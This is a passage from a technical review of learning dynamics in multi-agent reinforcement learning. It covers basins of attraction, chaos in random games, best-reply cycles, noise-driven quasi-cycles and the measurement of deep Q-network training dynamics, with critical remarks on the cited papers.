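The number of possible outcomes grows with the number of agents. In *Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes*, the agents that choose positions along a line each receive a share of the resource at every point in proportion to their influence there. Influence falls off with distance as a bell curve of width σ, the agent's reach. With a wide reach, all *N* agents gather at the average position of the resource. That arrangement is stable as long as

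$$\sigma > \sqrt{\frac{N-2}{N-1}}\;\sigma_B,$$

where $\sigma_B$ is the standard deviation of the resource. For two agents the limit is zero, so they always stay together. Three or more split up once their reach is short enough.

In the main example, the resource has two peaks and the limit for three agents is a reach of 0.189. Just below it, gradient learners spread out over three positions in a pitchfork bifurcation. At 0.158 this arrangement becomes unstable too, and the agents start chasing each other in a limit cycle. At 0.125, 97 per cent of 10,000 random starts ended in a cycle. At 0.05, every run ended with two agents at one peak and one at the other, and the starting positions determined which peak had two.

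The paper's independent Q-learners know only their own positions, choose partly at random and move on a coarse grid. They show the same pitchfork and cycles as gradient learners but split at a slightly shorter reach, about 0.169 instead of 0.188 for three agents and 0.226 instead of 0.238 for six. The paper attributes the difference mainly to the grid, which hides small advantages of moving off-centre.

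With six agents, several arrangements are stable, and they differ in who gains. If four agents share one peak and two share the other, each group takes half the resource. Each agent in the larger group gets 12.5 per cent and each agent in the smaller group gets 25 per cent, although all six follow the same rule.

### Mapping basins by sampling

Formulas for basin boundaries are rare. The influencer's game has an exact condition for the first split, but the shapes of its basins are unknown. Researchers therefore estimate the size of a basin by running the system from many random starting points until it settles and counting how often each outcome occurs. If a share *p* of all starts leads to an outcome, the standard error of the estimate from *n* runs is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Martucci and colleagues used 2,000 runs per setting, so their estimated shares have standard errors of at most about one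 percentage point.

The main advantage of random starting points over a regular grid is that the error does not depend on the number of variables. A grid with ten values for each of six variables would take a million runs. Leonardos and Piliouras started 100 runs of a game with ten actions per agent, one near each pair of actions. The runs first settled on different outcomes, but after a period of high exploration all 100 ended on the same one, which happened to be the best. These starts were all near the corners of an 18-dimensional space and covered little of its interior.

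A small sample of runs will usually find outcomes with large basins but can easily miss those with small ones. If each run has probability $p$ of reaching an outcome, the chance that $n$ independent runs all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. The shares in the table come from the six-agent influencer's game, each at a different reach or spacing of the peaks.

| Outcome | Share of starts | Chance that 5 runs miss it | Chance that 20 runs miss it | Runs needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it |
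|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents at each peak | 40% | 8% | below 0.01% | 6 |
| Five at one peak, one at the other | 8% | 66% | 19% | 36 |
| Five at one peak, one at the other | 3% | 86% | 54% | 99 |

An experimenter who trains with five random seeds and gets the same result each time may conclude that the system has one outcome when it has several. Five runs can give the same result even when almost half of all starting points lead to a different one.

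The estimate also depends on how the starting points are sampled. Learners that begin with all value estimates near zero choose almost at random. In Leonardos and Piliouras's Stag Hunt, these agents always end up hunting hare, because hunting stag is the better choice only if the other agent does so more than 60 per cent of the time. Running more seeds with the same initial values would never reveal the better equilibrium. For ordinary Q-learning, the sample must therefore cover different initial value estimates as well as different initial policies.

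Researchers also have to decide when a run has settled, which is hard because a long metastable phase can look like an attractor. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) avoids waiting for runs to settle. It defines a ball around each stable equilibrium within which an existing theorem guarantees attraction, then analyzes the probability that an algorithm enters the desired ball within a fixed number of steps. The ball may be much smaller than the full basin, so a run that has not entered it in that time could still do so later.

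## Games with many actions and many players

Most of the games discussed so far have only two or three actions, and researchers often chose them because they expected cycles, chaos or several outcomes. Such examples show that complex dynamics are possible, but not how common they are. One way to find out is to generate games at random and record how learning behaves in each.

### Learning in random games

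Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, filled the payoff tables of two-player games with random numbers from a normal distribution, then kept each table fixed while the players learned. Sanders and colleagues extended the method to *p* players. The players follow a version of experience-weighted attraction, a learning model that behavioural economists have fitted to people's choices in experiments. Each player has *N* actions and keeps a score $Q_i$ for each one. In every round, it updates the scores and turns them into a policy:

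$$Q_i \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i + R_i, \qquad x_i = \frac{e^{\beta Q_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta Q_j}}.$$

Here $R_i$ is the average payoff of action *i* against the other players' current policies. The symbol α now stands for memory loss, the fraction of each score that a player forgets per round, rather than a learning rate. The intensity of choice β determines how strongly a player favours high-scoring actions.

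At a fixed point, each score equals $R_i/\alpha$, so every policy is a softmax reply at temperature α/β. If α and β are small, the rule reduces to the Boltzmann Q-learning equation with exploration temperature *T* = α/β.

A third parameter, Γ, measures how closely the players' payoffs are aligned. At Γ = −1 the players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, at Γ = 0 their payoffs are unrelated, and at the maximum, Γ = *p* − 1, all players receive the same payoff.

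When α/β is high, learning converges to the same fixed point from every starting point, because forgetting erases the starting scores and pulls every policy towards random choice. When α/β is low, the outcome depends on Γ. If the players' interests conflict (Γ < 0), learning ends in limit cycles near the boundary of the stable region and mostly in chaos further away. If their interests are aligned (Γ > 0), a game can have many stable fixed points, and the starting point determines which one learning reaches, as in the Stag Hunt. Limit cycles are also common when Γ is only slightly positive.

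A small decrease in α can turn a limit cycle into chaos. For three players with 20 actions each, β = 0.05 and Γ = −0.5, Sanders and colleagues show a limit cycle at α = 0.038 and chaos at α = 0.037.

### Chaos in many dimensions

Galla and Farmer studied games with 50 actions per player, so the state had 98 variables. They computed all the Lyapunov exponents and used them to estimate the dimension of each attractor, roughly the number of variables needed to describe the motion on it. The dimension was highest when players forgot almost nothing and Γ was about −0.6, but Galla and Farmer could not explain why. On such attractors, a player may almost never use an action for a long time, giving it a probability as low as 10⁻⁷², and then suddenly use it often.

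An observer who forecasts by looking for similar past states needs a record that grows exponentially with the attractor's dimension. Finding a match within a tenth of the attractor's width in every direction takes about 100 observations in two dimensions and about 10²⁰ in twenty. This applies only to observers who rely on past data alone. Someone who knows the payoffs and can work out the learning rule, as Sakos and colleagues did for a small game, does not need to wait for a similar state to recur. Galla and Farmer conjectured that some games are unlearnable, in the sense that any learning algorithm would end in high-dimensional chaos. The abstract of the published version, *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2013), limits its claim about unpredictable behaviour to "at least for some learning algorithms".

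In the chaotic regime, total payoffs alternate between calm periods and bursts of rapid change. Financial markets show similar bursts, and Galla and Farmer suggest that complicated games may produce them generically. However, Sanders and colleagues note that very large fluctuations are exponentially rare in their model, whereas in markets their frequency falls more slowly with size, as a power law.

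### Where learning stops converging

Sanders and colleagues calculated the boundary of the stable region for infinitely many actions, using methods from the physics of disordered materials. With so many actions, the average payoff of each action is a sum of many small random terms, so it follows a normal distribution. All actions are then statistically alike, and an equation for one typical action can describe the whole game.

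This equation contains a random payoff and a feedback term. The spread of the random payoff depends on how unevenly the other players distribute their probabilities. The feedback term is proportional to Γ and arises because the others react when a player uses an action more often. The solution must be self-consistent, so the probabilities it gives for a typical action must be as uneven as those assumed for the other players. To test stability, Sanders and colleagues add a little noise at the fixed point and calculate whether the resulting fluctuations stay finite as they pass from player to player. The calculation works only when Γ is zero or negative, so the evidence for positive Γ comes from simulations.

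At Γ = 0 the feedback disappears, and a few lines of algebra give the boundary. Let *X* be the probability of an action divided by the average probability 1/*N*, and let *q* be the mean of *X*². Each of the other *p* − 1 players contributes a factor *q* to the variance of the average payoffs. The softmax rule then makes ln *X* normally distributed with variance $q^{p-1}/T^2$, where *T* = α/β. Since *X* has mean 1, this variance must also equal ln *q*:

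$$\ln q = \frac{q^{p-1}}{T^2}.$$

With *y* = (*p* − 1) ln *q*, the condition becomes $y e^{-y} = (p-1)/T^2$. The left-hand side can never exceed 1/*e*, so there is no solution unless

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} \ge \sqrt{e(p-1)}.$$

Below this value, uneven policies widen the spread of payoffs, which makes the policies more uneven, and the process has no resting point. The threshold is about 1.65 for two players and 4.95 for ten. The formula and the main text of the published paper show that adding players moves the boundary right, towards larger α/β, which enlarges the unstable region. One caption in the paper incorrectly describes the boundary as moving left.

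With many players, the boundary is nearly the same for every Γ between −1 and 0. With two players, it depends strongly on Γ, and in zero-sum games any memory loss is enough for stability. Zero-sum games with three or more players can be chaotic over a range of α/β, even with memory loss.

In these games, learning reliably converges only if the players choose almost at random, so convergence in the stable region does not mean that they have found good strategies. At the threshold for two players, the standard deviation of ln *X* is 1. If each player has 50 actions, about two thirds of the actions then have probabilities between 0.4 and 3.3 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for random choice. At the threshold for ten players, the range narrows to between 1.4 and 2.6 per cent.

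### The units of the threshold

The conclusion that more players make convergence less likely depends on how β is measured. A player's opponents have $N^{p-1}$ combinations of actions. When they mix over all of them, good and bad payoffs largely cancel, and the differences between the player's average payoffs shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N^{p-1}}$. If the intensity of choice β stayed fixed as the game grew, the player would soon barely distinguish between its actions. Sanders and colleagues therefore scale β up by $\sqrt{N^{p-1}}$, and their threshold refers to the rescaled value. Dividing the threshold by $\sqrt{N^{p-1}}$ gives the threshold temperature in standard deviations of the individual payoffs.

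| Players | Actions per player | Threshold for α/β at Γ = 0 | Threshold in payoff standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 1.65 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 12 | 2.33 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.86 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 4 | 3.30 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.95 | 0.00016 |

Adding players does not cause chaos by itself. If the temperature and the number of actions stay fixed as players join, learning becomes more likely to converge, but to nearly random play. The finding that complex dynamics dominate in large games assumes that players respond more sharply as the average differences between their actions shrink, which is reasonable for agents that still learn something useful in a large game.

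### Checking the boundary with simulations

Games with many players and many actions are too big to simulate. A game with ten players and ten actions each has 100 billion random payoffs. Sanders and colleagues therefore tested the sizes in the first four rows of the table, with 500 random starts for each combination of parameters.

For two players with 50 actions, the simulated boundary was close to the calculated one. For five players with four actions, learning converged at lower values of α/β than the theory predicts, so the formula overstates the instability of small games. This mismatch is consistent with the theory's assumption of infinitely many actions. In two-player simulations by Sanders and colleagues, the results matched the theory better as the number of actions rose to 50.

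The simulations are better evidence about convergence than about chaos. The procedure labelled a run chaotic if it had not reached a fixed point or a cycle after 500,000 rounds, but some runs look chaotic for a very long time and then suddenly settle. Sanders and colleagues report that Lyapunov exponents confirmed chaos in most unsettled cases, but did not publish them.

### Are random games a fair test?

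Real games have structure that random games lack. In a congestion game, a driver's travel time depends only on how many others choose the same route, while in a random game the payoffs of two similar outcomes are unrelated. A structured game can behave quite differently from random games near it on Galla and Farmer's diagram. They argue that a game's position on the diagram still gives a good estimate of its stability, because any game is a possible draw from the random ensemble, but this is unconvincing because a structured game can be an extremely unlikely draw.

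*Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer, 2019) offers a better defence of studying random games. It treats them as a null model, as the ecologist Robert May did with random ecosystems. May found that random ecosystems become less stable as they grow, yet many large real ecosystems have lasted for a long time. This contradiction led ecologists to look for the structure that makes real ecosystems stable. Random games can likewise show what to expect when nothing in a game's structure favours convergence.

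A second objection is that the players have too much information, since they learn what every action would have earned on average, including those they did not take. Sanders and colleagues expect that noisy, partial information would make complex dynamics more common, and they report that Galla and Farmer found no dramatic difference between the noisy and noise-free versions for two players. But the noise in that comparison came from sampling the opponent's actions, so the comparison does not cover ordinary Q-learners, whose estimates for actions they rarely take go out of date.

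It is also unclear which parameters are realistic. Galla and Farmer cite experiments on human play, which suggest an α/β of about 0.03. This value could lie in the chaotic region unless the game is close to zero-sum. However, the experiments used games with few actions, and the fitted values varied widely. The ratio depends on the units of the payoffs, so the experimental value is hard to place on a diagram for large random games.

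### Best-reply cycles

The most serious objection is that all these results come from one family of algorithms. Pangallo and colleagues addressed it by looking for a property of the game itself that predicts whether learning will fail to converge. They imagined two players who take turns, each choosing the best reply to the other's last action. This process leads either to a Nash equilibrium in fixed actions or to a cycle. In Matching Pennies, the players cycle through all four outcomes forever, while in the Stag Hunt they settle at one of the two equilibria.

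Let *C* be the number of actions per player that lie on best-reply cycles and *n* the number of equilibria in fixed actions. The predictor is

$$F = \frac{C}{C+n}.$$

A game with one such equilibrium and one cycle through two actions of each player has *F* = 2/3. *F* exactly equals the share of starting points from which best replies lead to a cycle, averaged over all games with the same set of cycles and equilibria.

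Pangallo and colleagues tested six algorithms, none of which simply plays best replies: a reinforcement learning rule, fictitious play, the replicator dynamics, experience-weighted attraction with and without noise, and a version in which players anticipate their opponent's next update. They ran each algorithm from 100 starting points in 1,000 random games with 20 actions per player and unrelated payoffs, then compared *F* with how often learning failed to converge. The fit (*R*²) was 0.78 for fictitious play and between 0.83 and 0.87 for the others.

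These figures are averages over groups of games with the same cycles and equilibria, and individual games are harder to predict. Even with no cycles and a single equilibrium in fixed actions, learning failed to converge in about 35 per cent of runs, and in about 60 per cent under the replicator dynamics. One reason is that a player may have almost stopped playing its best reply. In one example, the probability of the best action had fallen to about 10⁻⁵³. Another action, which was better than the current one but not the best, took over long before the best one could recover, and the players stayed in a cycle they would have avoided by playing best replies.

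Best-reply cycles become much more common as games grow and players' interests diverge. About 85 per cent of games with two actions per player and unrelated payoffs have no such cycle, compared with 2.7 per cent of games with ten actions per player and a payoff correlation of −0.7. In *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics*, Wiese and Heinrich (2021) showed that the share of random games in which successive best replies converge goes to zero as the number of players or actions grows.

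A game's structure protects against non-convergence only if the payoffs fit that structure almost exactly. In a potential game, for example, a single function gives every player's gain from switching actions, so best replies cannot cycle. Pangallo and colleagues found that small random changes to the payoffs of potential games caused a disproportionately large increase in non-convergence.

The choice of algorithm still matters. In large competitive games, fictitious play often converged to a mixed equilibrium, while the other algorithms rarely converged. Pangallo and colleagues also left out algorithms designed to converge, since they wanted to describe people and animals. Their results therefore provide little evidence about what engineers could achieve by choosing the learning rule. Even engineers face limits, because *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* proves that in some games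 no dynamics can converge to the Nash equilibria from every starting point. The theorem doesn't establish how common such games are.

### Exploration in networks

In the random games of Sanders and colleagues, every payoff depends on the actions of all players. In many real systems, each agent interacts with only a few neighbours, and the amount of exploration needed for convergence then depends on the number of neighbours instead of the total number of agents.

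To see why in a simple case, suppose that each agent has two actions, plays a separate game with each of at most *d* neighbours and adds up the rewards. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between the rewards of agent *i*'s two actions, and let *S* be the largest change in that difference that one neighbour can cause by switching actions. If we rescale time to remove the learning rate, the log-odds $u_i$ again follow $du_i/dt = \Delta_i/T - u_i$.

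Now compare two runs from different starting points. Let *D* be the largest gap between them in any agent's log-odds. A gap of *D* in a neighbour's log-odds changes that neighbour's probabilities by at most *D*/4, so all the neighbours together can change $\Delta_i/T$ by at most *dSD*/(4*T*). The friction term −$u_i$ closes the gap at a rate of *D*. The largest gap therefore shrinks to zero if

$$T > \frac{dS}{4},$$

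and every run ends at the same fixed point, however many agents there are.

In the matching game of the previous section, *S* is 2, so the condition is *T* > *d*/2. For two agents the threshold is 0.5, which is where the pitchfork bifurcation occurs. Agents in a ring have two neighbours each, so the threshold is 1 however many agents there are. If 101 agents all play with one another, it is 50. The congestion games discussed earlier are also densely connected, since every driver affects every other, and a larger population can cause chaos in them. If the agents average their rewards over neighbours instead of adding them up, the threshold in the matching game is 0.5 for any network.

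The condition guarantees convergence but is not always necessary. For example, two agents playing Matching Pennies converge at any positive temperature in continuous time. For more irregular networks, Geng and colleagues cite 2025 work by Hussain and others on Q-learning in random networks, where the agents ignore future rewards.

Some networks need no exploration to avoid cycles and chaos. Griffin and colleagues found that the replicator dynamics cannot produce either on any network where every agent plays the same symmetric two-action game with each neighbour. Two neighbours influence each other equally, so these are potential games, and the function that tracks the agents' gains keeps rising until their policies stop changing. Chaos can occur when agents have a third action, as in rock-paper-scissors on a triangle, or when payoffs differ from pair to pair, as in a densely connected two-action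 game studied by Czechowski and Piliouras.

### Large populations on networks

Agents in a large network usually start with different policies. Hu and colleagues show that these differences, which could make the agents' joint behaviour harder to predict, can fade. Each node of their network is a population of the regret-based learners described earlier. All members of a population face the same average opponents, so new experience affects them equally. Because their regrets are averages over all past rounds, the initial differences between those regrets shrink in proportion to 1/*t*, and the population behaves more and more like a single smooth Q-learner.

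This allowed Hu and colleagues to prove convergence to quantal response equilibria in networks of potential games, as well as in the zero-sum networks mentioned earlier. Potential games can have several equilibria, and in the simulations the initial variety of policies seemed to influence which one a population reached. Its effect can thus persist after the variety has disappeared. The proofs do not cover networks that mix competition and common interests in other ways, where the random-game results suggest that instability is common.

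The number of neighbours also affects how fast agents learn in Geng and colleagues' model of networked Q-learners, because an agent can update its values for a situation only when at least one of its games is in that situation. If each game is in a given situation 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, an agent with one neighbour can update its values for that situation in 10 per cent of rounds, an agent with four neighbours in 34 per cent, and an agent with ten in 65 per cent.

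To keep the equations manageable, Geng and colleagues use an approximation from statistical physics, which assumes that the mix of neighbours around an agent's neighbours can be predicted from the agent. The equations follow the distribution of value estimates instead of each agent separately, so they do not become harder to solve as the population grows. They agreed well with simulations of individual agents, but they describe how the population changes and do not guarantee that it settles.

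## Randomness and neural networks

The equations in the previous sections describe the average update, but real agents learn from samples, so their updates deviate randomly from that average. Larger batches shrink these deviations but do not remove them. Over a long run, the deviations can keep agents oscillating around a stable fixed point or carry them from one basin of attraction to another.

### Oscillations that noise keeps alive

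Galla (2009), in *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning*, studied two agents that play rock-paper-scissors and observe *K* of each other's moves between updates. The agents score and choose actions as in the random games of the previous section, with memory loss *m* and intensity of choice β, but they average payoffs over the observed moves instead of the opponent's actual policy. For infinite batches, the eigenvalues at even play are

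$$1 - m \pm \frac{i\beta}{\sqrt{3}}.$$

With β = 0.1, the fixed point is stable if *m* is above about 0.0017. At *m* = 0.01, each update shrinks a small displacement by 0.8 per cent and rotates it by about 3.3 degrees. The agents should therefore spiral inwards, taking 108 updates to complete each loop and ending it about 60 per cent closer to the fixed point.

In a finite batch, the observed moves differ by chance from the opponent's true probabilities, so every update also contains a small random push. Let *D* be the mean squared distance of the scores from the fixed point, *s*² the mean squared size of a push and ρ ≈ 0.992 the factor by which an update shrinks the distance. The distance stops growing, on average, when

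$$D = \rho^2 D + s^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D = \frac{s^2}{1-\rho^2} \approx 60\,s^2.$$

The typical distance is thus nearly eight times the size of a single push. Each update also rotates the displacement, so the accumulated pushes drive the agents around the fixed point at roughly the period of the spiral. Physicists call this irregular oscillation a quasi-cycle. In the linear approximation, the probability of playing rock has a mean of 1/3 and a standard deviation of about 0.07 for batches of 10 moves, or 0.007 for batches of 1,000.

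This dependence on batch size distinguishes a quasi-cycle from a limit cycle. Quadrupling the batch size halves the amplitude of a quasi-cycle, whereas a limit cycle keeps its amplitude as the noise disappears. Averaging learning curves over many runs can hide a quasi-cycle, because the oscillations in different runs are out of step and cancel.

Noise can also produce cycles in learning rules designed to converge. *Lagging anchor* dynamics, which draw each agent towards a slowly moving average of its earlier policies, converge in Matching Pennies if the agents know each other's policies. *Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics* (2011) reports that quasi-cycles appear when the agents have to estimate those policies from samples. *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (2011) also finds noise-sustained cycles in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma.

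### Noise with and without a restoring pull

The size of a quasi-cycle depends on how strongly the average update pulls the agents back. *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) compares two continuous-time games in which each agent chooses a number and follows its payoff gradient, with random shocks of strength σ.

In the first game, agents without noise circle the equilibrium, as in Matching Pennies. With noise, they drift outwards, much as agents with noisy payoffs do in Matching Pennies. Their mean squared distance from the equilibrium grows without limit, by 2σ² per unit of time. They have no stationary distribution, which is a probability distribution over states that learning leaves unchanged.

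In the second game, the gradients point straight at the equilibrium. The agents end up fluctuating around it with a mean squared distance of σ², and their stationary distribution is a bell curve centred there. Lotidis and colleagues prove similar results for strongly monotone games, in which the joint pull towards equilibrium is at least proportional to the distance from it.

A game given by a payoff table is never strongly monotone, because an agent's average reward is linear in its own probabilities, so its gradient doesn't change when only its own policy changes. Exploration can supply the missing pull toward equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, adding noise of strength σ to the equations near even odds gives a stationary mean squared distance from even odds of σ²/*T*, where *T* is the exploration temperature. Cutting the temperature from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the fluctuations about three times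 as wide if the noise stays the same.

Without exploration, noise pushes each agent towards always playing a single action. Cauvin and colleagues prove that every agent comes arbitrarily close to doing so within a finite time, whatever the payoffs and the noise level. The joint policy can converge only to a Nash equilibrium in which each agent always plays the same action. Their theorem covers continuous-time learning with random payoff shocks, so it need not hold for every algorithm that samples its actions.

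### Switching between basins

If a system has several attractors, a rare run of random pushes in the same direction can carry the agents across a basin boundary. Each attractor is then metastable, and the outcome depends on how hard each attractor is to leave as well as on the size of its basin.

The general theory of such escapes, which comes from physics and probability, shows that when the noise is weak, waiting times are approximately exponentially distributed and grow rapidly as the noise weakens. *Endogenous business cycles via state-dependent saving and noise-induced metastability* (2026) summarises this result for an economic model with two attractors. With an exponential waiting time, a run that has stayed in one place for a million rounds is just as likely to leave in the next thousand as one that has just arrived. If the mean waiting time is ten times the length of an experiment,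 about 10 per cent of runs will switch and the rest will look permanently settled.

Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, examined this effect in a Prisoner's Dilemma where agents remember the previous round. Mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and a lone cooperator −0.2. The agents use an ε-greedy relative of Q-learning. Three pairs of strategies can be stable:

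- **Always defect** needs no condition on the discount factor.
- **Grim trigger**, introduced earlier, is fragile, because one accidental defection usually leads to a long spell of mutual defection.
- **Win-stay, lose-shift** means cooperating after mutual cooperation and also after mutual defection. After one accidental defection, both agents defect once and then cooperate again.

Only the third strategy gives robust cooperation. Without exploration, an agent that defects against it gains 0.5 now and loses 1 in the next round, so the strategy is stable if the discount factor exceeds 0.5. This threshold rises to about 0.60 when agents explore 10 per cent of the time and 0.93 when they explore 30 per cent.

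Barfuss and Meylahn first ran the deterministic equations, which have no noise, from 250 random sets of starting values. At most 40 to 50 per cent of the starts led to win-stay, lose-shift, and only when the learning and exploration rates were small. They then simulated 1,000 noisy runs with batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, and the share in win-stay, lose-shift rose to over 80 per cent. The shares in the other two strategies rose and then fell, which suggests that many runs settled there before noise moved them out.

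Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that win-stay, lose-shift prevails because it is harder to leave, but they did not calculate escape times. The simplest version of escape theory would also predict much slower switching with larger batches, but in their robustness checks, batch sizes from 1,000 to 10,000 had no consistent effect on the final level of cooperation or the time needed to reach it.

Noise can only select among outcomes that are stable in the game, so it doesn't favour cooperation in general. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 used in earlier sections, a player who defects against win-stay, lose-shift gains 2 now and loses 2 in the next round. Win-stay, lose-shift would therefore be stable only with a discount factor above 1, which is impossible, so no amount of noise could make it a lasting outcome.

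### Four measurements of a training run

Researchers usually cannot write down a neural network's average update and compute its eigenvalues, but they can record the agents' state after each update and analyse the path. Rudd-Jones and colleagues use four measurements from the study of dynamical systems.

Researchers estimate the **stationary distribution** by training with several random seeds, discarding an initial stretch of each run and counting how often the remaining states fall in each region. A compact cloud of states suggests a noisy fixed point, and a ring suggests a cycle. To summarise the spread in one number, they calculate the covariance matrix of the state variables and take its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).

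The **largest Lyapunov exponent** normally requires two runs from almost identical starts. With a single recorded path, researchers can instead use pairs of moments at which the agents were in similar states:

1. For each recorded state, find its nearest neighbour among the other states, leaving out those recorded shortly before or after it.
2. Follow both states forwards along the path and record the distance between them after each update.
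3. Average the logarithm of this distance over all pairs.
4. Plot the average against the number of updates. The slope of the straight part is the estimate.

A **recurrence plot** has time on both axes and a dot wherever the states at two times are closer than a chosen distance. Rudd-Jones and colleagues choose that distance so that dots fill a target share of the plot, for example 8 per cent. A diagonal line means the agents followed the same stretch of path twice, and the gap between regularly spaced diagonals gives the period. Noise breaks the lines into scattered dots.

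The **correlation dimension** measures how the recorded states fill space. Let *C*(*r*) be the share of pairs of states less than *r* apart. For small *r*, doubling *r* doubles *C*(*r*) if the states lie along a curve and quadruples *C*(*r*) if they fill an area. The dimension is the slope of ln *C*(*r*) against ln *r* at small *r*, so an ideal limit cycle has dimension 1. A chaotic attractor often has a dimension that is not a whole number.

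### Deep Q-networks in five environments

Rudd-Jones and colleagues applied these tools to independent deep Q-networks, agents that store their value estimates in a neural network instead of a table. Two such agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma, Matching Pennies, the Stag Hunt and Chicken, a game in which mutual aggression is the worst outcome. In a fifth environment, Simple Spread, three agents had to cover separate landmarks without colliding. The 2026 journal version gives these averages over eight random seeds.

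| Environment | Spread (Frobenius norm) | Largest Lyapunov exponent | Correlation dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.102 | about 0 | 0.438 |
| Matching Pennies | 2.351 | 0.039 | 1.154 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.553 | about 0 | 0.628 |
| Chicken | 0.118 | about 0 | 0.760 |
| Simple Spread | 0.956 | about 0 | 0.441 |

Matching Pennies stands out on every measure, and its recurrence plot has the regularly spaced diagonals expected of a cycle. When Rudd-Jones and colleagues compared algorithms in the matrix games, tabular Q-learning and a policy gradient method stayed close to the replicator dynamics at small learning rates. Deep Q-networks with softmax exploration departed from those dynamics, producing expanding cycles in Matching Pennies and drifting towards one corner in Chicken.

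The exploration rule also affected the outcome. With softmax exploration in the Prisoner's Dilemma, most of the stationary distribution lay near mutual defection, whereas with ε-greedy exploration the agents reached one of two fixed points.

The payoff table for the Prisoner's Dilemma appears to have its action labels swapped. It gives each agent 1 for mutual cooperation and 3 for mutual defection, and "cooperating" gives a higher payoff whatever the other agent does. Swapping the labels back restores the usual game. The labels don't affect the exponent or the dimension, but a reader who relies on them will misread which corner is mutual defection.

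Rudd-Jones and colleagues also varied two parameters in Matching Pennies. In these runs, the exploration rate started at 0.9 and decayed to a final value. According to their measurements, a final rate of zero led to a fixed point. A small positive final rate produced cycles, and a larger one made the path less structured.

They report that raising the discount factor towards 1 suppressed cycling. Their recurrence plots don't fit easily with this, because a higher discount factor went with a more regular path, not with the absence of a cycle. At a final exploration rate of 0.05, they describe a clear limit cycle for a discount factor of 0.99 and only a noisier quasi-cycle for 0.5. At a final rate of 0.4, they see the beginnings of chaos for 0.99 and almost pure noise for 0.5.

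The fixed point at zero exploration is also puzzling, because a tabular Q-learner would eventually switch actions. If both agents in Matching Pennies always repeat the same actions, one of them loses every round, and its value estimate for the losing action keeps falling until it drops below the estimate for the other action. The networks' value estimates for the two actions could be staying nearly equal while the agents continue to alternate between them, or the runs could have ended before the next switch.

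### Is the exponent evidence of chaos?

Rudd-Jones and colleagues describe the positive exponent in Matching Pennies as consistent with cyclical behaviour, although their own guide lists a positive exponent as evidence of chaos. A limit cycle without noise has an exponent of zero, so a positive exponent is inconsistent with a cycle unless noise has raised the estimate.

Noise can easily do that. If two neighbouring states move apart at random, with no tendency for small differences to grow, their distance increases roughly as the square root of the number of updates, and its logarithm as half the logarithm of that number. Between the 5th and the 30th update, the logarithm of the distance rises by about 0.9. A straight line through those two points has a slope of 0.036, close to the 0.039 in the table. Over a later stretch, the slope would stay the same if the separation were exponential but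 would be smaller if it were random.

A better test would train two copies of the system, starting from almost identical networks and using the same random numbers. Noise would then affect both copies in the same way, so any separation would come from the learning dynamics. A tiny difference between the networks can still complicate the test by occasionally making one copy choose a different action, which suddenly separates the two.

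The dimension of 1.154 does not settle the question either. It is above 1, as the paper predicts for a chaotic attractor, but noise thickens a closed loop into a band, which also has a measured dimension between 1 and 2. The confidence interval of ±0.075 describes variation between seeds and does not correct for this bias. Chaos remains possible, since the networks have many parameters and update in discrete steps, but a noisy cycle explains the same measurements more simply.

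The exponents near zero are also ambiguous. A stable fixed point should have a negative exponent, but the nearest-neighbour method has trouble detecting negative exponents because it starts from unusually close pairs of points, which noise soon returns to a typical distance. The Prisoner's Dilemma and Simple Spread have almost the same exponent and dimension, yet Rudd-Jones and colleagues interpret the first as a fixed point and the second as a quasi-cycle. They base this distinction on the larger spread and the blurred diagonal band in the recurrence plot, but spread is hard to compare between environments with different networks and reward scales.

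In the parameter sweeps for Matching Pennies, the scale for the plotted exponents ends near 0.015, less than half the value in the table. The paper does not explain this difference.

### Networks, policies and unfinished runs

All four measurements depend on how the distance between two states is defined. Different value estimates can produce the same softmax policy, as in the tabular learners of Goll and colleagues. Different network weights can also produce the same output, for example when two hidden units are swapped along with all their connections. Agents can therefore return to an old policy with weights far from their earlier values, and a recurrence plot of the weights would not show the return.

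The opposite can happen under ε-greedy exploration. If two actions have nearly equal values, a tiny change in the network's weights can change which one is ranked higher. At an exploration rate of 0.05, the probability of choosing the action that was ranked higher then drops from 97.5 to 2.5 per cent.

The spread of 2.351 in Matching Pennies is too large to come from the two agents' probabilities of heads. A probability has a variance of at most 0.25, so the Frobenius norm of their two-by-two covariance matrix is at most 0.5. The table must therefore describe other quantities, probably value estimates, and a cycle in those quantities can differ in shape from the cycle in behaviour. Measuring the distance between the agents' action probabilities in a fixed set of situations would avoid this problem.

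The measurements also depend on the assumption that discarding the start of a run leaves only its long-run behaviour. Goll and colleagues' tabular agents cooperated for two million rounds before they began to oscillate, whereas the recurrence plots of Rudd-Jones and colleagues cover about 14,000 time steps. The algorithms differ, so these times are not directly comparable, but slow drift can distort all the measurements. A run that is still moving slowly towards a fixed point can have a correlation dimension between 0 and 1, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the run had already reached the fixed point, noise around that point would fill the surrounding space and give a higher dimension at small distances.

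Rudd-Jones and colleagues say their estimates may be sensitive to the discarded period, the number of dimensions and any projection to fewer variables. They propose using the exponent and the dimension to steer training, for example by rewarding a meta-learner for suppressing cycles. The estimates would have to distinguish cycles from noise, since otherwise the meta-learner might remove useful exploration instead.

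### Differences between seeds in larger games

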